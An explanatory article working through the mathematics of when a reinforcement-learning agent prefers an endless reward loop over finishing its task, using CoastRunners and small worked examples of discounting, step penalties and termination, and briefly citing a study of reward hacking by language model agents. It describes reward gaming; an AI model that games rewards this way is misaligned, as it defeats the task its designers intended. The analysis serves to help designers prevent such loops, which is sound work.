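# How discount factors and episode termination decide whether a reward loop beats finishing the task

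## Reward loops and the terms needed to compare them with a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number called a reward, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward in the long run. A reward loop is a sequence of states and actions that ends where it began and gives some reward along the way, so the agent can repeat it for as long as the environment keeps running. Loops matter most when the environment also contains a task that can be finished, such as a race, because the agent may then collect more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

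*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players see the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

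OpenAI blamed the reward function, so it proposed training on human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's attempts, and transferring an understanding of a race's goal from many similar games. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. It said this reward had changed the optimal policy (the best available way of behaving) to going in circles. This differs slightly from OpenAI's account, in which the points were the game's own score.

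Both accounts cover only the rewards. But a score is a plain total over a stretch of play, so a loop adds more to it the longer play lasts. OpenAI's post doesn't include the episode length or the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The comparison of scores is therefore good evidence that circling won under OpenAI's settings, but not evidence of whether the same boat with the same targets would circle under different ones.

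Designers still have to guard against such loops ten years later. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which deals with agents that work through long tasks using images, gives no progress reward for holding, losing and regaining the same evidence.

### What the agent maximises

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given step. For the boat, it would include position, speed and which targets are standing. An action is what the agent does in a state, and a policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which can be zero or negative.

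Some tasks end and some don't. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a task episodic if the interaction stops once the agent enters a terminal state, and he defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and pays zero from then on. A new episode may then begin from a fresh starting state. A continuing task (Murphy's word is "continual") is one in which the interaction can go on for ever. The zero in the definition of a terminal state is easy to pass over, but it has a large effect on the comparison between looping and finishing: an agent that reaches a terminal state gives up every reward it could still have collected in that episode. A goal that ends the episode therefore has a price as well as a reward. (An episode can also stop merely because a clock runs out, which is a different kind of ending and need not carry the same price.)

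The return is the quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible. It is the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the step the agent is about to take, r₁ is the reward for the step after that, and so on. In an episodic task, every term after the terminal state is zero. When rewards or movements are random, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum.

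With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards, which may have no finite value in a task that never ends. The total from a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step grows without limit. A second loop that gives 2 per step is ahead at every step, but its total is also infinite, so the totals give no reason to prefer it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that an infinite value cannot be compared with a finite value or another infinite one. They trace one solution, the average reward per step, to Ronald Howard (1960), and another, the discounted sum, to David Blackwell (1962), who took it up after Richard Bellman had studied it in 1957. Most of reinforcement learning uses the discounted sum.

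Discounting keeps the loop's return finite because later terms shrink fast enough. Let S be the discounted return of a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step. After one step the agent has collected 1 and faces the same future, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The loop's return is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. If no reward exceeds M, no policy can have a return above M/(1 − γ).

### What the discount factor stands for

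Discounting by γ keeps the sum of rewards finite and makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. With γ = 1 and no reward except for escaping, an agent that gets out of a maze after ten steps earns the same as one that gets out after ten thousand. Murphy gives figures for γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, enough of a difference to favour the quicker route. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward.

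One can also read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Suppose each step has a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode, whatever the agent does. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the discounted return without that risk. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore behaves as if it expected the episode to last about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

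In some environments, γ is literally a survival probability. Dewanto and Gallagher list engine failures, a robot that somebody switches off, and money that loses value over time as cases in which γ is part of the problem itself. They distinguish these from environments where the designer adds γ. The survival reading also assumes that the chance of ending is the same in every state and for every action, and they warn that it can mislead when this is not so. A goal that ends the episode violates this assumption, because whether the agent reaches it depends on the agent's actions.

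The value of γ can change which behaviour is best, however that value was set. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that for a finite problem, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The best policy can switch at the threshold between neighbouring intervals, possibly from looping to finishing.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a six-state example in which discounting alone makes the agent miss its goal. The agent minimises costs, which is equivalent to maximising rewards with the sign reversed. It starts at state 0 on a line of states numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is state 5. A move from state x costs x + 1, so the walk to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also stay at state 0 by pushing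 against the wall, which costs 1 each time. Without discounting, pushing for ever costs an infinite amount, so the walk is better. Substituting γ = 0.9 into the paper's formula gives a cost of 10 for pushing for ever and about 11.4 for the walk, so the lowest-cost plan never reaches the goal.

Georgiev and colleagues regard discounting as a heuristic with little meaning in engineering, and would rather have designers specify the real resources a task uses, such as time, energy or money. They accept that a careful choice of γ, perhaps one very close to 1, could avoid the failure. This works for a loop that penalizes the agent at every step, because a higher γ gives later penalties more weight and so lowers the loop's return. It doesn't carry over directly to a loop that rewards the agent, because a higher γ then raises the loop's return.

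*What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) suggests the opposite, that a lower γ may discourage looping. Tractography is the tracing of nerve fibres through a brain scan, and agents trained for it can circle inside the white matter to avoid reaching the grey matter, because more steps bring more reward. Most of the paper's agents ended up with γ between 0.5 and 0.85, below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The reasoning is that turning back takes the agent out of line with the fibres and loses it reward at first, and a low γ gives the later gains too little weight to make up for the loss. This is one of several hypotheses for why low values did well there, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. It is compatible with the advice to raise γ, because that advice applies to loops whose larger losses come later, whereas this loop loses reward at first and gains it later.

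### The best policy and the policy that training finds

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return, given the environment, the rewards and γ. An optimal policy is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone trains an agent. Training produces a learned policy, which may or may not be optimal.

In small mazes, Georgiev and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state, 100 times at each of several levels of exploration. In one maze with no randomness in its movements, no run learned the correct values for every state when half or fewer of the moves were exploratory, but every run did when 90 percent were. The less exploratory learners still learned the correct value of the starting square, and did so sooner, so a learner can be correct along its usual route and wrong elsewhere. When the researchers made about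 one move in a thousand go astray in the same maze, a learner that never explored on purpose took paths ranging from 64 to 27,731 steps.

An agent may therefore circle because circling is optimal, or because it has never learned what the goal is worth. It may also head for the goal only because it has never found the loop. Its behaviour alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Language models add another, since they can act in an environment without any training on its rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes such a test on Boat Race, a small grid environment derived from the CoastRunners problem, in which GPT-5-mini collected about 9 of roughly 50 possible points of visible reward. A score that low is evidence about the model, but not about which route the rewards favour.

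The calculations for the example below are for optimal policies, meaning the behaviour a perfect learner would end up with. They therefore show which behaviour the rewards and settings push a real learner towards.

### A loop and a goal eleven steps away

In an example small enough to work by hand, an agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay in A for a reward of 1 or set off towards a goal. Reaching the goal takes 11 steps. The first ten give no reward, and the eleventh gives 100 and ends the episode.

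```
   stay: +1 per step
     +-----+
     |     |
     +-->[ A ]--> o --> o --> ... --> o --> [ GOAL ]
               0     0     0       0    +100, episode ends

         |<------------- 11 steps ------------->|
```

The loop reward is r = 1, the distance is d = 11 and the finishing reward is R = 100. To keep the arithmetic short, the loop in this example is a single state that leads back to itself. In CoastRunners, the boat's lap took many steps and gave reward unevenly, and the game had no separate reward for finishing, only more targets along the way.

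The two plans produce these streams of reward:

- staying: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and so on without end
- walking: ten zeros, then 100, then zeros for ever

The first reward in each stream counts in full because it has no delay. The 100 arrives on the eleventh step, after ten steps of delay, so it adds 100γ¹⁰ to the return.

Without a time limit, the agent only needs to compare two plans, staying in the loop forever and leaving immediately. It could also stay for a while and then leave, but that is never better than the better of those two. Each lap returns the agent to A with the same choices and the same future as before, so if leaving is better after fifty laps, it was already better at the start. This argument fails under a time limit, because less time remains after the fiftieth lap than after the first.

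The diagram doesn't show which plan the designer wants. State A could be the lagoon and the goal the finishing line. State A could also represent a cart that earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, in which case the designer wants the agent to stay, and walking to the goal is a distraction that ends in a reward. If the numbers are the same, the optimal policy is the same under both descriptions.

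The rewards and the distance to the goal stay fixed. We can vary the discount factor, a penalty on every step, a limit on episode length, and what the agent assumes in its estimates about the time after an episode stops. The question is which of these settings make the agent circle and which make it reach the goal.

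## When the loop is worth more than the goal

If the rewards and the distance are fixed, the discount factor γ alone can determine whether the agent circles or walks to the goal. To find the value of γ at which the agent's choice changes, we need each plan's return as a function of γ.

A loop that pays 1 per step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), so a loop that pays r per step has r times that:

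L = r/(1 − γ)

The goal pays once, on step d, after d − 1 steps of delay. The return from leaving at once is

F = γ^(d−1) × R

The optimal plan is to finish when F is larger than L and to loop when L is larger. When they are equal, both plans are optimal.

### A goal one step away

If d = 1, the finishing reward is not discounted, so F = R. The loop is then worth more than finishing when r/(1 − γ) > R, or equivalently when γ > 1 − r/R. For r = 1 and R = 100, the threshold is γ = 0.99, where looping forever is worth exactly 100.

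If γ is above 1 − r/R, the loop is worth more than the goal however far away the goal is, because distance can only lower F. Raising the finishing reward raises this threshold slowly. With r = 1, it is 0.995 for R = 200 and 0.999 for R = 1,000. Without discounting, a larger finishing reward may not help at all, since *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) proves that if every reward is positive, the policy with the highest total undiscounted reward avoids terminal states.

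Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi give an even smaller example in *What is your discount factor?*. The agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 on every later step. The first option is worth 1 and the second is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the second is better when γ is greater than one half.

The loop competes with the goal only because reaching the goal ends the episode. In a contrasting teaching exercise by Humphrys, in *Exercise*, an agent chooses between a reward of 5 now and 100 one step later, and either choice leads into an endless loop that gives 1 per step. The returns are 5 + γ + γ² + … and 100γ + γ² + …, which are identical from the γ² term on. Waiting for the 100 is better when γ exceeds 5/99, or about 0.051. Without the loops, the threshold would be 0.05. The loops barely affect the decision because the agent gets their reward either way.

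### A goal eleven steps away

At d = 11 the finishing reward shrinks on the way, and a second threshold appears. Finishing is better when 100γ¹⁰ > 1/(1 − γ), or equivalently when

γ¹⁰(1 − γ) > 0.01

The factor γ¹⁰ is the share of the 100 that remains after discounting, and it grows with γ. The factor 1 − γ falls as γ rises, reflecting the loop's growing return. Their product is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, with a single peak in between. It rises above 0.01 at γ ≈ 0.715 and falls below it at γ ≈ 0.989, so finishing is optimal only between those two values.

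| γ | Loop for ever | Walk to the goal | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | loop |
| 0.98 | 50 | 81.7 | finish |
| 0.995 | 200 | 95.1 | loop |

The agent loops at discount factors of 0.7 and 0.995, but for different reasons. At 0.7 the goal is too far away, because ten steps of delay reduce the finishing reward from 100 to less than 3. If the agent started one step closer, that value would rise to 4.0 and finishing would be optimal. At 0.995 the distance hardly matters, since the walk reduces the finishing reward by only about 5 percent. The agent still loops because the loop is worth 200, while even an adjacent goal would be worth only 100.

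The upper threshold falls within the range of discount factors that people use. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the loop is worth 100 and the goal 90.4, so the optimal agent circles. At 0.98, the goal is worth much more than the loop, so the optimal agent finishes the task. Someone who tried only one of these values would have no indication that the other produces the opposite behaviour.

The second reversal depends on the goal giving its reward only once. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compares three routes, each ending in a loop, with larger rewards in the loops further away. At γ = 0.9 the returns, from nearest to furthest, are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the middle route is best. At γ = 0.2 the nearest is best, and the furthest has the highest long-run average reward. As γ rises, the best choice there only moves further out, whereas in the running example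 it moves from the loop to the goal and then back to the loop, because the loop's repeated rewards eventually outweigh the goal's single one.

Smallwood's theorem, which divides the range of γ into finitely many intervals, allows for this. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues note that one policy can be optimal on two separate intervals. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) similarly states that a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 may also be optimal at some lower γ but not somewhere in between. Every finite problem has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, a classical result that *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates. Here that policy is to loop, and its last interval starts at γ = 0.989.

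Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues wanted to infer, from an agent's policy, the discount factors that would explain it. If a perfect learner circles in the running example, its γ is either below 0.715 or above 0.989, but the circling doesn't show which. To stop it, a designer needs to raise γ if the agent is short-sighted and lower it if the agent is far-sighted. A designer who guesses wrong and makes a small change will see no improvement, and may conclude that γ has nothing to do with the problem.

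### When no discount factor leads to the goal

The band between the thresholds exists only if the peak of γ^(d−1)(1 − γ) is higher than r/R. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(d − 1)γ^(d−2) − dγ^(d−1) = 0, so γ = (d − 1)/d

For d = 11, the ratio of the goal's value to the loop's peaks at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, where the goal is worth about 38.6 and the loop 11. An agent with that γ behaves as if it expected the episode to last 1/(1 − γ) = 11 steps, exactly the length of the walk.

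Substituting (d − 1)/d into the product gives a peak of (d − 1)^(d−1)/d^d. Some discount factor therefore makes finishing optimal only if

R/r > d^d/(d − 1)^(d−1)

The right-hand side is about 28.5 for d = 11, and the example's R/r of 100 is well above that. With R still at 100, a loop that gives more than about 3.5 reward per step would beat the goal at every γ.

For longer walks, the right-hand side is close to 2.72 × (d − ½), so the finishing reward has to grow roughly in proportion to the distance. If r and R stay at 1 and 100, a goal 20 steps away has a band from about 0.876 to 0.987. At 37 steps the band narrows to about 0.970 to 0.976, and at 38 steps it disappears. From that distance on, no value of γ makes finishing better than looping, so something else has to change.

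In larger problems, nobody can read the thresholds off a formula like this. Dewanto and Gallagher study the critical discount factor, above which the policy that is best for γ near 1 stays optimal. They call it hard to determine even when the rewards and movements are fully known. In a small navigation grid, they estimated it at about 0.83 from learning runs; a lower γ gave worse policies and a higher one slowed learning. Across three families of environments, it varied with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function. Those environments don't pit a loop against a goal, so the 0.83 can't be applied to CoastRunners, but the formula above also suggests that the threshold would depend on size and reward.

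### Looping for a while and then finishing

Staying for a while and then leaving is never better than the better of the two pure plans, and its return shows how far it falls short. Suppose the agent stays for n steps and then walks. By leaving, it gives up the loop's later rewards, which are worth γⁿL, so the stay is worth (1 − γⁿ)L. The walk is worth F from the moment it starts, but it starts n steps late, so it adds γⁿF. The total is

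(1 − γⁿ)L + γⁿF

The two weights are positive for any n above zero and add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of L and F and can't exceed the larger of them. At γ = 0.98, staying for fifty steps and then leaving is worth 61.5, between the loop's 50 and the goal's 81.7. An agent that leaves at a random time can't expect more than the larger of L and F either, because its expected return is an average of these totals.

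One more step in the loop gains the agent r = 1 but delays the finish by a step, which loses it (1 − γ)F. At γ = 0.98 the loss is 1.63, so the agent should leave now. At γ = 0.995 the loss is only 0.48, so staying is better. The comparison is the same after every further step, so the optimal agent at γ = 0.995 keeps postponing the goal and never finishes, although it never has a reason to reject the goal for good.

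This is a special case of a general result that Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues start from. For discounted returns, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. "Fifty laps, then leave" requires a count of laps, which state A doesn't contain. The argument would fail if the loop changed as the agent used it. If the targets wore out, for example, the fiftieth lap would not be worth the same as the first, and a mixed plan could be best.

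### A loop that pays once per lap

Most real loops take more than one step. Suppose a lap lasts k steps and pays c on its last step, and that the agent can leave only at the start of a lap. The first payment arrives after k − 1 steps of delay and each later one k steps after the one before, so the return is

γ^(k−1) × c/(1 − γᵏ)

When γ is close to 1, this is nearly (c/k)/(1 − γ), the return from a loop that gives the average reward c/k at every step. At lower γ, the timing of the reward starts to matter. For example, a 20-step lap that gives a reward of 20 has the same average rate as before. At γ = 0.98 the loop is worth 41.0, compared with 50 if the reward were spread evenly over the steps. At γ = 0.7 it is worth 0.02 instead of 3.3, because the first reward is nineteen steps away.

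The upper threshold hardly moves, from 0.989 to about 0.990, but the lower one disappears, because the goal's reward now arrives sooner than the first lap's and a short-sighted agent prefers it. The lower threshold disappears whenever a lap is at least as long as the walk and gives its reward only at the end, provided c is smaller than R. If the reward of 20 came on the first step of each lap instead, the loop would be worth 20.0 at γ = 0.7, and the short-sighted agent would prefer it by a wider margin than in the original example.

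So the upper threshold depends mostly on the loop's average reward, and the lower threshold on how soon the rewards begin. When a boat has to wait for targets to reappear, predicting what a strongly discounting agent would do requires knowing both how many points each lap gives and when in the lap they come.

### A loop that can end by accident

Loops can also be dangerous. Suppose that each step in the loop pays r and then, with probability h, something ends the episode. The return satisfies L = r + γ(1 − h)L, because the agent faces the same future only if the accident doesn't happen. Solving for L gives

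L = r/(1 − γ(1 − h))

This is the old formula with γ(1 − h) in place of γ. The change makes sense if γ is read as a survival probability, because the chances of surviving two independent hazards multiply.

Small accident rates have large effects when γ is high. At γ = 0.995 and h = 0.01, the combined factor is about 0.985 and the loop's value falls from 200 to 66.9. If the walk is safe, the goal is still worth 95.1, so the agent should finish. An accident rate of about 0.55 percent per step is enough to make finishing the better choice.

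Danger confined to the loop always favours the goal, but danger that is equal in the loop and on the walk can favour either plan. In the equal case, the substitution applies to both plans, and finishing is optimal when γ(1 − h) lies between 0.715 and 0.989. At γ = 0.995, that is an accident rate between about 0.6 and 28 percent. Below this range the agent should stay in the loop. Above it the agent should also stay, because it would so rarely survive the walk that it does better to collect the loop's immediate rewards.

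The survival reading also lets designers choose γ from facts about a machine, but a γ justified this way can make looping worse. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) takes a process with one-hour steps and a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998, and concludes that discount factors very close to 1 are valid in engineering. With that γ, a loop that yields a reward of 1 per step is worth about 491,000, far more than a goal worth 100.

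A constant h is a strong assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies agents whose chance of being stopped depends on the costs accumulated during the episode, and treats the chance of continuing as a changing discount factor. An overseer who tolerates a few laps and then loses patience would be one example. The early laps would be safer than the later ones, so the weighted-average argument would no longer hold, and the best plan could well be to circle for a while and leave the loop before being stopped.

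### When every step costs something

So far, the loop has been attractive because it gives reward. Georgiev and colleagues prove that discounting can also lead to endless looping when the loop only adds cost, as it does when the step penalty is large enough. Their Proposition 3 covers planning problems in which every action has a positive cost except stopping at the goal, which has zero cost. If one policy reaches the goal at a finite total cost and another enters a cycle, then for some costs and some discount factor, the policy with the lowest discounted cost never reaches the goal, so its undiscounted cost is infinite.

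The proof compares the discounted cost of repeating a cycle forever with that of reaching the goal. If one lap of an N-step cycle has a discounted cost of C, the total for repeating it forever is C/(1 − γᴺ), the same form as the return from a loop that gives a reward once per lap. This total is finite for any γ below 1. The route to the goal also has a finite discounted cost, and one can choose the costs and γ so that the cycle's total is smaller.

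The proposition is only that such costs exist. It doesn't imply that discounting endangers every task with a goal. If every step costs the same, circling never beats walking to the goal when γ is above 0, because both have the same cost per step and the walk's costs stop at the goal. Every action in the paper's grid mazes costs the same, so this failure can't occur there. It requires a route to the goal whose steps cost more than the loop's, at least for part of the way.

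Their line of six states, where each step towards the goal costs 1 more than the last, is built like that. From state 0, pushing against the wall for ever costs 1/(1 − γ) and walking costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. Over the first five steps the walk costs γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + 4γ⁴ more than pushing, and from then on pushing costs γ⁵/(1 − γ) more than having arrived. Setting the two differences equal, dividing by γ and multiplying by 1 − γ leaves

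1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = 5γ⁴

Pushing against the wall and walking to the goal have the same total discounted penalty at γ ≈ 0.916. Below this threshold the agent pushes forever, and above it the agent walks to the goal. At γ = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for pushing and about 3.6 for walking. At γ = 0.95, it is 20 for pushing and about 13.1 for walking. There is no second threshold, because the penalty for pushing grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the penalty for walking never exceeds 15.

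The threshold is 0.916 for an agent that starts at the wall, but it falls to about 0.907 from state 1, 0.863 from state 2 and 0.586 from state 3. From state 4, one step from the goal, finishing is better at any γ above 0. As γ rises, the states switch from retreating to advancing one at a time, starting with those nearest the goal. This matches Smallwood's theorem that the optimal policies of neighbouring intervals differ at a single state. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy finishes from state 2 but goes back to the wall from state 1, so a test that started the agent halfway would miss the problem.

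The two examples give little support for a general rule about γ. At 0.9, the agent passes the rewarding loop and reaches the goal in one example but gets stuck at the wall in the other. At 0.99, it gets past the wall but stays in the loop. It finishes both tasks only when γ is between about 0.916 and 0.989.

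## What a step penalty can and cannot fix

When the goal is 38 steps away, no discount factor makes the walk worth more than the loop. A designer who still wants the agent to finish can add a step penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward at every step until the episode ends, whether the agent is looping or walking to the goal.

The loop now gives r − p per step, and the walk costs p on each of its d steps, including the one that reaches the goal:

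L = (r − p)/(1 − γ)

F = γ^(d−1) × R − p(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ and cancelling the −p that appears on each side shows that the loop wins when

r − pγᵈ > (1 − γ)γ^(d−1) × R

The −p cancels for the first d steps because both plans incur it. The penalty affects the choice only after that, when an agent in the loop still incurs it and an agent at the goal does not. Discounted back to the start, that difference totals pγᵈ/(1 − γ).

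The smallest penalty that makes finishing as good as looping is therefore

p = (r − (1 − γ)γ^(d−1) × R)/γᵈ

In the running example, the smallest step penalty that stops the loop from beating the finish is about 0.11 at γ = 0.99, 0.55 at γ = 0.995 and 0.91 at γ = 0.999. In the limit γ = 1 it equals the loop reward r, because any smaller penalty leaves the loop with a positive reward per step, so its total grows without limit. For a far-sighted agent, a penalty of r is always enough here.

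A short-sighted agent needs a much larger penalty, about 7.7 at γ = 0.7. The two plans differ in penalties only after the agent could have arrived. By then, discounting has reduced each unit of penalty to γ¹¹, or about 0.02, so these penalties have little effect on which plan it prefers.

When the goal is 38 steps away and γ = 0.995, a step penalty above about 0.71 makes finishing the task worth more than the reward loop, which changing γ alone could not do.

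### Failing on purpose

So far the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal. Suppose there is also a ditch one step from A. Driving into it ends the episode with no reward and no penalty beyond the usual step penalty p, so failing is worth −p.

Without a penalty the ditch is worth 0 and never tempts the agent. With one, it offers a quick way to stop paying. The walk takes d − 1 more steps than the ditch, so finishing is better than failing only if the goal's discounted reward exceeds the penalties on those extra steps. This gives an upper bound on the penalty:

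p < (1 − γ)γ^(d−2) × R/(1 − γ^(d−1))

At γ = 0.995 the bound is about 9.8, so the penalty has to lie between 0.55 and 9.8.

| Penalty (γ = 0.995) | Loop for ever | Walk to the goal | Fail at once | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 95.1 | 0 | loop |
| 0.5 | 100 | 89.7 | −0.5 | loop |
| 1 | 0 | 84.4 | −1 | finish |
| 5 | −800 | 41.5 | −5 | finish |
| 12 | −2,200 | −33.6 | −12 | fail |

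At γ = 0.7 there is no such window. Failing becomes better than looping once p exceeds r/γ, about 1.43, but finishing doesn't beat looping until p reaches 7.7. As the penalty rises, the agent goes straight from looping to failing. At p = 5, looping is worth −13.3, finishing −13.5 and failing −5.

Without a step penalty, finishing is optimal in the running example only when γ is between 0.715 and 0.989. For every γ between about 0.712 and 1, some penalty makes finishing optimal. A penalty can therefore stop a far-sighted agent from looping, but it does almost nothing to stop a short-sighted one.

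The range of penalties that work also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. As γ approaches 1, the penalty has to be at least 1 to stop the loop and less than 100/(d − 1) to keep the agent out of the ditch, where d is the number of steps to the goal. If the goal is 101 or more steps away, no penalty works at any γ.

A designer could also penalize the failure, but would have to know about the ditch to do so. At γ = 0.7, no step penalty would make finishing optimal unless the failure penalty exceeded about 14.7.

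### Why a constant changes the best policy

In a continuing task, subtracting the same penalty p from every reward lowers every policy's discounted return by p/(1 − γ), so the policies keep the same order. In Humphrys's exercise, where both choices lead into an endless loop, a step penalty of any size leaves the threshold at 5/99.

In an episodic task the penalty stops at the terminal state. An episode of N steps loses

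p(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = p/(1 − γ) − γᴺp/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a bonus that is larger the sooner the episode ends. Subtracting p at each step therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as instead adding γp/(1 − γ) to the reward for reaching any terminal state.

At γ = 0.995, a step penalty of 0.554 is equivalent to a refund of about 110 when the episode ends. For the walk to the finish, this has the same effect as raising the finishing reward from 100 to 210. But ending in the ditch brings the same refund ten steps earlier, which is why a large penalty leads to failure.

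This suggests that a larger finishing reward would work better for the short-sighted agent. At γ = 0.7, raising the reward from 100 to just over 118 makes finishing optimal, which no step penalty could do, because the agent receives the extra reward only for finishing. For far-sighted agents, a step penalty works better. At γ = 0.999, the finishing reward would have to be about 1,010, and the required reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the penalty never needs to exceed 1.

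When every step gives the same reward, only the sign of that reward determines whether longer or shorter episodes are better. At any γ between 0 and 1, a positive reward favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* for environments without randomness, given the usual terminal value of zero.

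The experiments tested both positive and negative step rewards, with γ = 0.99 and episodes capped at 500 steps. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, each step gave +1, and the standard algorithm A2C learned to keep the pole up until the cap. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, each step gave −1, and both A2C and another algorithm, DQN, learned to finish in under 100 steps.

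A loop that gives reward breaks the theorem's condition, because its steps earn a different reward from the walk's steps. The size of the penalty then matters, and making every lap a net loss may not be enough. With γ = 0.7 and p = 1.2, the running example's loop loses 0.2 per step but is still the best plan. Its discounted return is −0.67, compared with −1.10 for walking and −1.2 for failing.

Yin and colleagues give a three-state example in which a loop loses reward on every lap but still beats ending the episode at every γ below 1. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second state, the agent can end the episode for another −1 or return to the first state for a reward of γ. Each lap has an undiscounted total of γ − 1, so the total for circling forever is minus infinity. But the discounted return of circling from the first state is −1, compared with −1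 − γ for ending the episode.

The paper concludes that raising γ doesn't reliably prevent loops. Its example supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the reward for going back equals γ, so raising γ also raises that reward. If the reward is fixed at 0.9, the optimal agent stops circling once γ exceeds about 0.966.

### Traps that keep charging

*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots that can fall into traps such as steep slopes and staircases. If every action has a penalty and there is no discounting, the best plan is guaranteed to reach the goal whenever some plan can. With discounting, neither action penalties nor a reward at the goal gives that guarantee.

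Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 11 steps or a one-step shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise traps the robot forever.

- With a goal reward of 100 and no penalty, the safe route is worth 100γ¹⁰ and the shortcut 50.
- With a penalty of 1 per step and no goal reward, the safe route costs (1 − γ¹¹)/(1 − γ) and the shortcut costs 1 + ½γ/(1 − γ).

Under either scheme, the safe route is best only when γ¹⁰ > ½, which means γ must be above about 0.933. Below that, the robot takes the shortcut despite an even chance of never arriving. Without discounting, the shortcut's expected total penalty is infinite, so the robot takes the safe route. Koenig and Liu interpret discounting as a form of optimism under uncertainty, which fits the robot's choice of the shortcut when γ is low.

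The guarantee doesn't cover the ditch in the running example because the ditch, unlike a staircase, stops the penalties. At γ = 1, a step penalty above 10 still makes driving into the ditch the best plan. Whether step penalties are safe therefore depends on whether an agent keeps incurring them after it fails.

### Penalties and the speed of learning

Designers also often add penalties because an agent learns faster with them. Earlier work had concluded that an agent starting with no information could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal, even when nothing was random. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising each action, or changing the agent's initial values, is enough to make the problem tractable.

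*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) draws on a 1993 paper to explain why a step penalty can speed up learning. Suppose all the agent's estimates start at zero. If only the goal gives reward, the estimates don't change until the agent happens to reach it, so the agent wanders at random. If every step gives a reward of −1, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it tries those. The number of steps needed to reach the goal is then at most proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

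They repeated the comparison on a line of 60 states with γ = 0.95 and found that step penalties led to faster learning than a goal reward alone. They also measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It was about 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1 and about 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step.

That factor of 20 follows from the refund argument. The rewards are attached to states rather than moves, so the refund on arrival is p/(1 − γ), which is 20p at γ = 0.95. The penalty widens the gap by acting as a larger goal reward. Faster exploration is a separate benefit that comes from how the penalties compare with the starting estimates.

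Sowerby and colleagues also looked for ways to reward progress along the line. When their algorithm could choose a reward for every state, it kept all the intermediate ones negative so that the agent wouldn't prefer those states to the goal. The agent then gets a smaller penalty as it progresses, and any loop it repeats adds up to a negative reward.

Giving partial credit through a smaller penalty in some states doesn't always help. In one design, the penalty was 0.7 in every third state and 1 in the others, and the goal gave a reward of 1. The agent learned more slowly with this design than when every state before the goal had a penalty of 1. Rewards that rose towards the goal worked better than either.

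### A bonus for staying alive

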